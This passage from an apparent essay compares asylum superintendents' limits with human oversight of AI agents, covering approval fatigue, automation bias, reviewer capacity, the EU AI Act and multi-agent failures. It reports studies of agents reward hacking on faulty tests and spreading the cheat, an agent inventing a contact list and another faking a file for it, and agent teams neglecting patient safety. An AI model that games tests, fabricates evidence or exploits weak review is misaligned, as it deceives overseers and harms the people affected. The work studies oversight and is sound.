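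Evers's statistical test is weak, however. Fitting a straight line to 150 years of data is a poor way to detect a rate that stayed level until about 1850 and then fell. The hospitals he pooled also differed in their patients and in what they called a cure, which would hide a moderate change. Earle followed the same twenty institutions through nearly 39,000 admissions, and the fall of twelve percentage points he found is better evidence than Evers's failure to find one.

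Evers is more convincing in arguing that the numbers mean little. In the late eighteenth century, the old York Asylum, which reformers later exposed as a cruel prison, reported that it cured half its patients. Unless cruelty worked about as well as Woodward's kindness, the two asylums were not measuring the same thing. Butler's figures raise a similar doubt. In 1883, 84 per cent of its new patients had been ill for less than a year, so at Woodward's rates about two-thirds of them should have recovered. Butler usually reported about half that. The gap between these two respectable New England hospitals was more than twice as large as the fall that Earle found. Lost attention can hardly explain it, because Butler's rate had been steady since it opened.

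### How much to blame on growth

Growth damaged individual care. The superintendent's limited time made this likely, and doctors, inspectors and patients who disagreed about much else described it happening. Growth wasn't the only cause, though. Tight public spending left attendants with too many patients, and late in the century doctors' pessimism about treatment gave them a reason not to try. Either could damage care in a small asylum, but without them one superintendent would still have struggled to know a thousand patients.

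The argument that the loss of care reduced recoveries is much weaker. Recorded recoveries probably did fall by about a quarter between the early years of the American hospitals and the 1870s, and less attention may have contributed. But harder cases, or doctors who judged recovery more strictly, could account for the whole fall. Separating these causes would require recovery rates for recent cases at one hospital before and after it grew, with the same definition of recovery throughout. Superintendents had promised to cure 80 or 90 per cent of recent cases, and Earle came to believe that 10 per cent of all the insane was the most anyone could cure, but much of the drop between those figures did not reflect a change in how many patients recovered.

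## How much AI activity people can review one case at a time

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's computer, and others are on a server the whole team uses. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern to pick out the old ones, and proposes a command to delete them all. But the request was vague, and the programmer may have wanted to delete only the branches on her own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of mistakes by its coding agent, Claude Code.

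Before the command runs, the programmer sees it on her screen and has to decide whether to approve it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. To choose well, she would need to know which branches the pattern matches, who made them, whether anyone still needs the work and whether another copy exists, but the command doesn't show any of this.

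*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the same criticism of approval prompts in general, that they show commands rather than what the commands will do to a person's files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in the study. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

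Even a clear command may not give a reviewer enough information to judge it. An agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. A reviewer who sees only the last step can't tell that it is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a study of four approval screens, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. The plainest screen left out the details of the command, the rules and the agent's earlier actions. The fullest one linked the earlier actions to the new one and explained their combined effect.

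Requests from a personal agent can be easier to review. If the request is to buy a £40 kettle, the agent's owner can read the price and knows whether she wants a kettle. She is less likely to know whether the shop is genuine or what the agent has told it about her.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 per cent. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

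These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can reach. The other 720 would have interrupted the user for approval, but an automated reviewer decided them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. If the reviewer was roughly right, a perfectly attentive person would have approved 99 per cent of the requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

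Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. They may pay more attention to plans because a plan is in ordinary language and concerns something they care about. But rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a better one, so the gap is an imperfect measure of attention.

It is also hard to tell why someone approved an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit agents to do, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users give it more freedom as they gain experience. Experienced users also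 interrupt it somewhat more often. Some of them have probably stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in, which could be a sensible use of their time.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit, formed after many harmless requests, of approving new ones without reading them. In 2026 both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity described it to a US government consultation as a core weakness of agents. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

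Of the 1,053 testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Fatigue explains few of the failures in this experiment, although the drop from 17 to 5 per cent is large and looks like fatigue. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 mistakes. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command would probably have approved it at the start of the session too, because they did not read it, did not understand it or did not care.

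The testers had less reason to care than most programmers, because they were working in a test environment where a deleted database would have done them no harm. A programmer protecting her own company's data would presumably do better than 13.6 per cent, though we can't tell from the experiment how much better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making its automated check the default.

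### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, and even alert people can have it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code with a defect that made the checks visibly fail. The researchers recorded what the participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt.

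Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Many did review the work, but they ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. Asking such a person "are you sure?" once more would be unlikely to help.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed twelve regular users of AI. One examined the system's work at first but stopped after it did well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while Codex worked. A third became careful again only when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

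The experiment had no comparison group checking code written by a colleague. People also miss bugs in each other's work, so some of these errors may have had little to do with trust in machines. This hardly matters for oversight, because in either case a reviewer confidently approved broken code.

### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

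The most direct measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, the doctors had become noticeably worse within months at finding growths the AI might miss.

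Programmers may also never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz soon afterwards, against 67 per cent for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is most of what a reviewer does. The quiz doesn't measure what people know after a year of work, but reviewers who learned this way would start at a disadvantage.

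### When more requests make review worse

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026) derives this from a simple model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program called a guard gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold sends the person more requests.

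The model gives the reviewer a capacity *C*, the number of requests he can handle before he gets tired. After *n* requests, his chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. At request 35 he catches 80 per cent, and from request 65 onward only 20 per cent. A dangerous action can therefore get through either because the guard fails to send it to him or because he is too tired to notice it.

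Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions for a coding agent. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if he reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case the reviewer did better when the guard held back about a third of the actions. This evidence comes from a simulation. The actions were labelled by Turan and scored by rules and a language model, and the formula stood in for a tired human reviewer. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as their workload grows.

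Language models also played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. If human reviewers disagree to a similar extent, there is often no agreed answer for judging whether a tired reviewer has made a mistake.

The percentages in the table would not apply to an ordinary working day. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed checking or blocking. By comparison, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot refused about one request in a hundred. The model's reviewer is also unrealistically good at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of them early in a session, a lower rate than the model's reviewer achieves when exhausted.

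The basic idea can still hold despite this. Suppose that a real reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in his first fifty requests and 5 per cent after that. If the guard picks out fifty requests containing ten dangerous ones, he catches 1.7 of them on average. If 200 safer requests, with only two dangerous ones among them, are then shuffled in, he reviews five times as many requests but catches about 0.9 of the twelve dangerous ones on average, about half as many as before.

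But if the extra 200 requests were just as risky as the first 50, the reviewer would catch about 3.7 dangerous actions by reviewing all of them. Sending fewer requests helps only if the guard can pick out the riskier ones.

### How many agents one person can watch

Engineers who study robots have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and others developed the idea in the early 2000s. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can work acceptably on its own. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person needs to check it and set it going again. Then

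fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

While one robot works alone, the person can attend to *NT* / *IT* others, so she can supervise *NT* / *IT* + 1 robots in total. If an agent can safely work alone for ten minutes (*NT*) and a check takes thirty seconds (*IT*), she can supervise 600 / 30 + 1 = 21 agents. This is the superintendent's time budget, *N* = *T* / *t*, for a single cycle of work and checking.

In OpenAI's snapshot, about one action in fourteen would have needed approval. If an agent acts every ten seconds, it would request approval every 139 seconds on average. One person spending thirty seconds on each check could keep up with four agents. If she needs two minutes to find out what a command would do, she could keep up with only one.

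Supervision is harder than this in practice, because agents do not stop at convenient intervals. When two stop at once, one has to wait. The person also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes her another thirty seconds each time, she can supervise only three agents instead of five.

The formula can also give an absurdly high answer. With automated review, the agent stopped to ask the user on only 3 of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot. At ten seconds an action, that is one interruption in more than nine hours, and a fan-out of over 1,100. The fan-out is this high because the agent stops less often, not because people have become better at supervising. It is meaningful only if the agent can safely be left alone for those nine hours. An agent can delete a database in a second, whereas a robot that wanders off course may take minutes to cause trouble.

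Agents that work in teams make this worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for more activity than its supervisors can keep up with. They point out that this can go on silently for a long time before anything breaks.

### Ten million agents

Ten million agents is now a realistic number. More than ten million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse can also spend money. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that demand was so high that Meta's chief executive had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

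Suppose ten million agents each take one consequential action a day, and a person needs thirty seconds to check each action. Checking them all would take about 83,000 hours a day. That would require about 10,400 people, each reviewing for eight hours without a break, seven days a week.

| Agents in use | Consequential actions per agent per day | Time per check | Eight-hour reviewer days needed daily |
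|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 | 30 seconds | 2,600 |
| 10 million | 1 | 30 seconds | 10,400 |
| 10 million | 10 | 30 seconds | 104,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 5 minutes | 104,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 30 seconds | 1,042,000 |

The first row is closer to Muse's present use. Zuckerberg said about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it every day (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). The last row is closer to Meta's plans, since the company is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years.

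A big company could afford ten thousand reviewers. At an assumed cost of $20 an hour, a thirty-second check costs 17 cents, or about $61 per user per year. Meta already makes a few hundred dollars a year from each user of its other apps, according to Zuckerberg. A much bigger obstacle is that the reviewers would be strangers, who would have to read the owner's messages to find out whether she wanted the kettle. Meta plans a version of Muse that would hide what users do even from its own staff, who could not review that activity at all.

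The owners could do the checking themselves. Each would spend thirty seconds a day, and every new agent would come with its own reviewer. This is practical for one purchase a day, and owners know their own wishes better than any employee could. It becomes impractical when each person has many decisions to make. Anthropic says programmers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. Two hundred careful checks of thirty seconds each would take an hour and forty minutes. At two seconds each, they would take less than seven minutes, and a busy programmer will clearly choose the quicker checks.

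### What Article 14 requires

European law relies on human oversight without saying how many cases one person can oversee. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or lending decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system with a button or similar means. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

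Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it generally does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article requires a check of each case only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of suspects. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An agent that writes code or makes purchases is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

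Under the original Act, these rules would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards were late. Under the proposal they would apply no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. A company could put one trained employee with a stop button in charge of 1,100 agents. Whether that counted as effective oversight would depend on how regulators and courts interpreted "effective".

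### Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

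Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it any better. An agency that wants to use the tool can point to the official who has the final say, which makes it harder for critics to object. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. Green would therefore require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopts the tool.

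One reply is that some oversight works, and that the law should require that kind. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse a command, but many probably lacked the knowledge or the motivation. A doctor who can examine the patient is in a much better position to disagree with a machine.

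Mitchell and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis but want to keep people involved. An agent can combine its tools in more ways than anyone can test in advance, so they think somebody has to judge its actions as it works. They propose that developers design agents around the reviewer's attention and that employers train and rotate reviewers. Another reason to keep a human decision-maker is that someone who has lost a benefit or a job may want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm.

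These replies are strongest where cases are few and the reviewer knows something about each one. They are much weaker for a programmer who gets two hundred prompts a day. Green's request for evidence seems right there, and it should apply to the alternatives as well. Anthropic used its evidence of poor human review to argue for an automated check, but people missing dangerous commands doesn't make the agent safe. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer whose own company's database is at stake has more reason to read the command than a paid tester did, but she may be no better at working out what it will do.

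## Where the comparison between asylums and AI oversight holds and where it fails

The comparison rests on an argument with four premises:

1. To supervise a case well, a supervisor has to know that case.
2. One person can know only so many cases.
3. The number of cases grows faster than the number of supervisors.
4. Past that limit, supervision continues in form but stops doing its job.

All four premises were roughly true of the asylums, although tight budgets and medical pessimism also helped to ruin individual care. If they are also true of AI, a company that promises to have a person check every action will end up with checks much like the superintendent's ten-second visits. But an AI agent differs from a patient in ways that affect every premise.

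### Studying one copy to learn about the rest

Jepson found that one man at the Retreat calmed down if somebody sat with him, but this was no help with the melancholy gardener. Instances of an AI model, by contrast, are copies. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who said that every server running a given Claude model loaded the same file, unchanged since launch. Studying one instance can therefore teach overseers a good deal about the others, whereas the two doctors at Hanwell could not learn as much about their other 1,019 patients by studying one.

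AI developers rely on the fact that what they learn about a model applies to every copy of it. They can run the model through thousands of test tasks before release and repeat a test from the same starting point, which no physician could do with a patient. This objection to the comparison is partly right, and it is stronger than the objection that machines aren't people.

However, an instance's behaviour depends on more than its weights, which are the numbers set during training and shared by all copies. It also depends on the instance's instructions, its tools, what it has read and who it is working for. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured some of these effects in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions were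 not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass it.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, with the same weights throughout. It cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. When Vaid added a sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Among agents in teams that did not get the sentence and had not yet seen any teammate's work, 4 of 68 cheated.

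An instance's history also affected how often it cheated. Agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating on one problem cheated on the next 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh instance took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Someone who had tested the model only on its own would have expected about 7 per cent.

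A supervisor therefore needs to know both the model and the case. When an agent proposes to delete a team's old branches, earlier testing can show how often the model picks too many, but not whether a colleague still needs one of these. Asylum doctors also combined general and particular knowledge, since they knew something about melancholia before they met any given melancholic patient. General knowledge is far more useful for AI, so a reviewer still has to learn about each case but has less to learn than Jepson did.

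### When every copy fails together

Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can also repeat across a whole population of copied agents, which has no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same point to whole economies, because hospitals, banks and schools often build on the same few models.

Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, and each makes a serious mistake one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about ten a day, and the company's staff will get used to finding and repairing them. If all the agents share one fault that a particular situation triggers, there may be no mistakes for ninety-nine days and a thousand on the hundredth. The average is the same, but the staff will have had no practice and will have far too much to repair. But a developer who finds the fault can correct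 it in every copy at once, whereas an asylum superintendent could not cure all his patients by curing one.

Shared faults also make a second instance less useful as a check on the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an odds ratio for how strongly two agents' failures were correlated, which would be 1 if the failures were unrelated. The lowest ratio was about 18.5, for agents built on models from different companies. The highest was about 784, for two instances of one model where the first handed its work to the second. Suppose the second agent fails at 5 per cent of the tasks that the first gets right. It would then fail at about half of the tasks that the first gets wrong if the ratio were 18.5, and at 98 per cent of them if it were 784. Mistakes that the first agent passed on may explain part of the highest ratio, but failures were also correlated when the agents worked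 separately.

People with the same training also make similar mistakes, so this is a difference of degree, but it may be growing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. It also describes an experiment in which five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed in the same places.

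### Records that anyone can search

A superintendent kept much of what he knew about his patients in his head, but an AI agent can leave a record of every command it runs. A supervisor can search the records of a thousand agents for deleted files in a few seconds. Manheim and Homewood compare such tools to a speedometer, which measures a car's speed better than the driver can judge it. With good tools, one person might know many more cases than Kirkbride's 250.

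How many more depends on what she has to do with the records. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day. Reading them all at five seconds each would take four hours, the same time the earlier estimate gave a superintendent for his whole round. If a search picks out the one action in a hundred that matters, she has about 29 to read and can cover a hundred agents in those four hours. But search doesn't make a difficult action easier to understand, and if she needs two minutes for each of the 29, she can cover only four agents.

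It also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Manheim and Homewood note that auditing a log works only if the auditor can tell from it what happened. That gets harder when several agents share a task, because each has its own context and no single record shows everything that happened. Reid and colleagues describe three ways an investigation can then fail. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

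The agents' written reasoning can help, and Reid and colleagues consider it one of the best tools available, but it doesn't always match the strategy the model acts on. An asylum doctor had a similar difficulty with an attendant's report, though he could go and look at the patient. There is therefore still a limit on what one person can know about AI agents, though it is much higher for simple questions, such as which agents deleted files, than for whether they should have.

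### Tasks that end and users who watch

Asylums came to hold more patients than their doctors could manage, largely because earlier patients stayed as new ones arrived. An AI agent's task, by contrast, may end in minutes, so today's tasks need not add to the number that people must supervise tomorrow.

An asylum doctor came to know his long-stay patients, but many of an agent's tasks are as new to the person checking them as new admissions were to the doctor. A doctor who missed something on Monday could also notice it on Tuesday, but if an agent deletes a database, noticing the next day may be too late.

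Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agents it started, which can keep running unseen, according to Reid and colleagues. Files last even longer. Reid and colleagues also describe a mid-2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Over four days, each agent spent more than eight hours searching for the list. Human review caught the mistake, and people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search continued until somebody stepped in to end it.

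A better reason to doubt that cases must outgrow supervisors is that the number of supervisors can grow too. Every personal AI agent comes with a user, whereas no county could have hired a new physician for each patient it admitted. Whether this solves the problem depends on whether users are more like physicians or untrained attendants.

A user of an AI agent is close to the case, like an asylum attendant, and knows things an expert doesn't, such as whether she wanted a kettle. She also has authority, like a physician, because she can stop the agent or change its instructions. But she has usually had no more training for the job than an attendant had in 1850. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers can approve their own use of an agent without any risk or compliance department. Software companies are also building agents into everyday office programs, so people with no technical background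 get them by default.

An untrained user may oversee an AI system well enough until the situation changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over when rain blinds its sensors. If a parent uses the car to send the children to school alone, the car works exactly as before, but nobody in it can take over.

Users can also benefit from an agent's misconduct. If an agent lies to a shop to get its user a refund, the user may never find out, and has little reason to complain if she does. An attendant caught neglecting a patient could at least expect trouble from the doctor.

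The number of cases need not outgrow the number of supervisors where each person has one agent, gives it a few jobs she understands, and suffers from its mistakes herself. These conditions don't hold for busy programmers, or for companies whose agents' mistakes harm their customers.

### What a check on each agent can miss

The superintendent continued his daily round long after he had stopped learning much about his patients from it. Approval fatigue can likewise turn approval prompts into a formality, but the number of prompts may not be the main problem. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so their review was weak from the start. Clearer screens and better-qualified reviewers might have helped even with the same number of prompts.

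Even if every reviewer is alert and competent, case-by-case review could still fail if the trouble lies in how agents work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine instances of the same model, one manager and eight coders. The task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

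The researchers asked for a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test records, which covered 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between missing the safety target and overspending.

Teams of agents made worse choices than lone agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, involving a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12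 to 17. A company couldn't have predicted these results by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on one task.

The manager had divided the program into eight parts, and each coder usually focused on its own part. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than lone agents. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave an emergency for someone else to handle.

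They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows the average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, and how much of that gain remained after they allowed for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 4 points |
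| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the lone agent's advantage disappears in the last column, so diffusion of responsibility probably explains much of the gap on this task. The calculation doesn't prove this, because runs in which somebody tested the program may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for its answers. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news recommender.

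Srinivasan and colleagues also tried teams in which another agent had to approve each piece of work before its coder could finish. In some of these teams, the reviewer was told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap. Both were close to case-by-case oversight, but with AI reviewers instead of people. A reviewer could approve eight sound pieces of code without discovering that the finished program sent septic patients home.

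The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Its success gives some support to the nineteenth-century doctors who wanted one superintendent with undivided responsibility. But the lead seems to have helped mainly because somebody now tested and repaired the finished program. The experiment gives no support to the belief, which Jacobi and Kirkbride also held, that the person in charge must know every case.

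Vaid's experiments show how a fault can spread between agents. The agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted there, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an almost perfect result for case-by-case review. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that next saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too.

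Some of those 59 would probably have cheated anyway, since agents that had seen no cheat still cheated at rates of about 6 to 44 per cent, depending on their instructions. The reviewer might also have caught most of the new cheats, but it would have been rejecting them one at a time while agents kept picking up the idea from the shared record.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Asylum attendants learned their work from colleagues on the ward and presumably picked up bad habits the same way.

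Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment with a single cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

The cheating did not always spread. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so neither study shows how often real teams of agents go wrong like this. Neither study used human reviewers, but a person who checks one action at a time sees no more of what passes between agents than the AI reviewers did.

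### Curing a patient and containing a machine

Superintendents supervised patients mainly to cure them, whereas people supervise AI agents mainly to protect others, so the loss of individual attention is less serious for AI. When Kirkbride and his doctors came back in the evening to talk with a patient, the conversation was part of the treatment, and a patient who missed it lost something even if nothing had gone wrong that day. An agent loses nothing when nobody reads its harmless commands. Moral treatment required attention to every patient, but Manheim and Homewood suggest that an AI text-adventure game may need no oversight at all.

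Asylums and AI oversight also have different purposes, so different results count as failure. Custodial care disappointed the reformers because it kept patients safe and orderly without making them well, but keeping an AI agent safe and orderly is most of what its supervisor is meant to do. People can also restrain an agent much more freely than a patient. Pinel saw that chains made patients violent. A company, however, can confine an agent to a sandbox or switch it off, and unless the agent has interests of its own, this leaves only the people who wanted its work worse off.

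AI oversight is harder in one respect, because the reviewer may never see the people harmed. In an asylum, the neglected patient was the one who suffered, and the doctor could at least see him on the next round. When an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the people harmed are the customers, possibly thousands of them, and the reviewer may never hear from any of them.

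## Limiting and sorting cases

If one person can properly supervise only so many cases, the simplest remedy is to limit how many each person takes on. The American superintendents unanimously set such a limit in 1851, at 250 patients in one building, but raised it to 600 fifteen years later.

### The vote for 600

The Association of Medical Superintendents of American Institutions for the Insane met in Washington in April 1866, and a stenographer recorded most of the debate for its *On Hospitals for the Insane*. Dr Ranney of Iowa said the hospitals were so crowded that they could hardly treat recent cases, which was one of their main purposes. Members knew that Massachusetts legislators readily paid an asylum's running costs but hesitated to spend $250,000 on a new one. An Indiana superintendent had asked for more room every year for ten years. Ohio had just agreed to double the size of two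 existing hospitals. Kirkbride admitted in *The Construction of Hospitals for the Insane* that it was often easier to get money for additions than for new hospitals.

The members themselves added to the pressure by resolving that every state should provide for all its insane, and that curable and supposedly incurable patients should not have separate institutions. Ordinary hospitals would therefore have to take in the thousands of chronic patients then living in poorhouses.

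Dr Nichols proposed the limit of 600 late in the session, after several members had left for home. Kirkbride, the president, objected that two-thirds of all the superintendents should be present to change a rule they had adopted unanimously. The members voted to postpone the question, then reversed that decision and passed the new limit by eight votes to six. Kirkbride later stressed how narrow the majority was, though Nichols said the absent members would have voted for it too.

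One of the eight was John Gray, whose asylum at Utica already had about 600 patients. Gray thought a hospital could grow as large as "a single governing head, under a general plan of management, can control", if the head could still attend to details. This allowed a much bigger hospital than Kirkbride's test of whether the head could visit every patient, because someone can control an institution without knowing everyone in it.

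Kirkbride kept to a limit of 250 patients per hospital. He agreed that an enlarged hospital was better than none, but said his book was about what was best. Like Arlidge, he also doubted that size saved money. When a hospital filled up, he wanted the state to build a second one, nearby if possible, and put the men in one and the women in the other. He had done this in Philadelphia, and at the Washington meeting Dr Chipley of Kentucky accused him of breaking his own rule. Kirkbride replied that the two hospitals were separate and that each would get its own superintendent when he resigned. Until then he was in charge of both, with about 500 patients between them, even though the reason for limiting patients per building was to limit the number under each superintendent.

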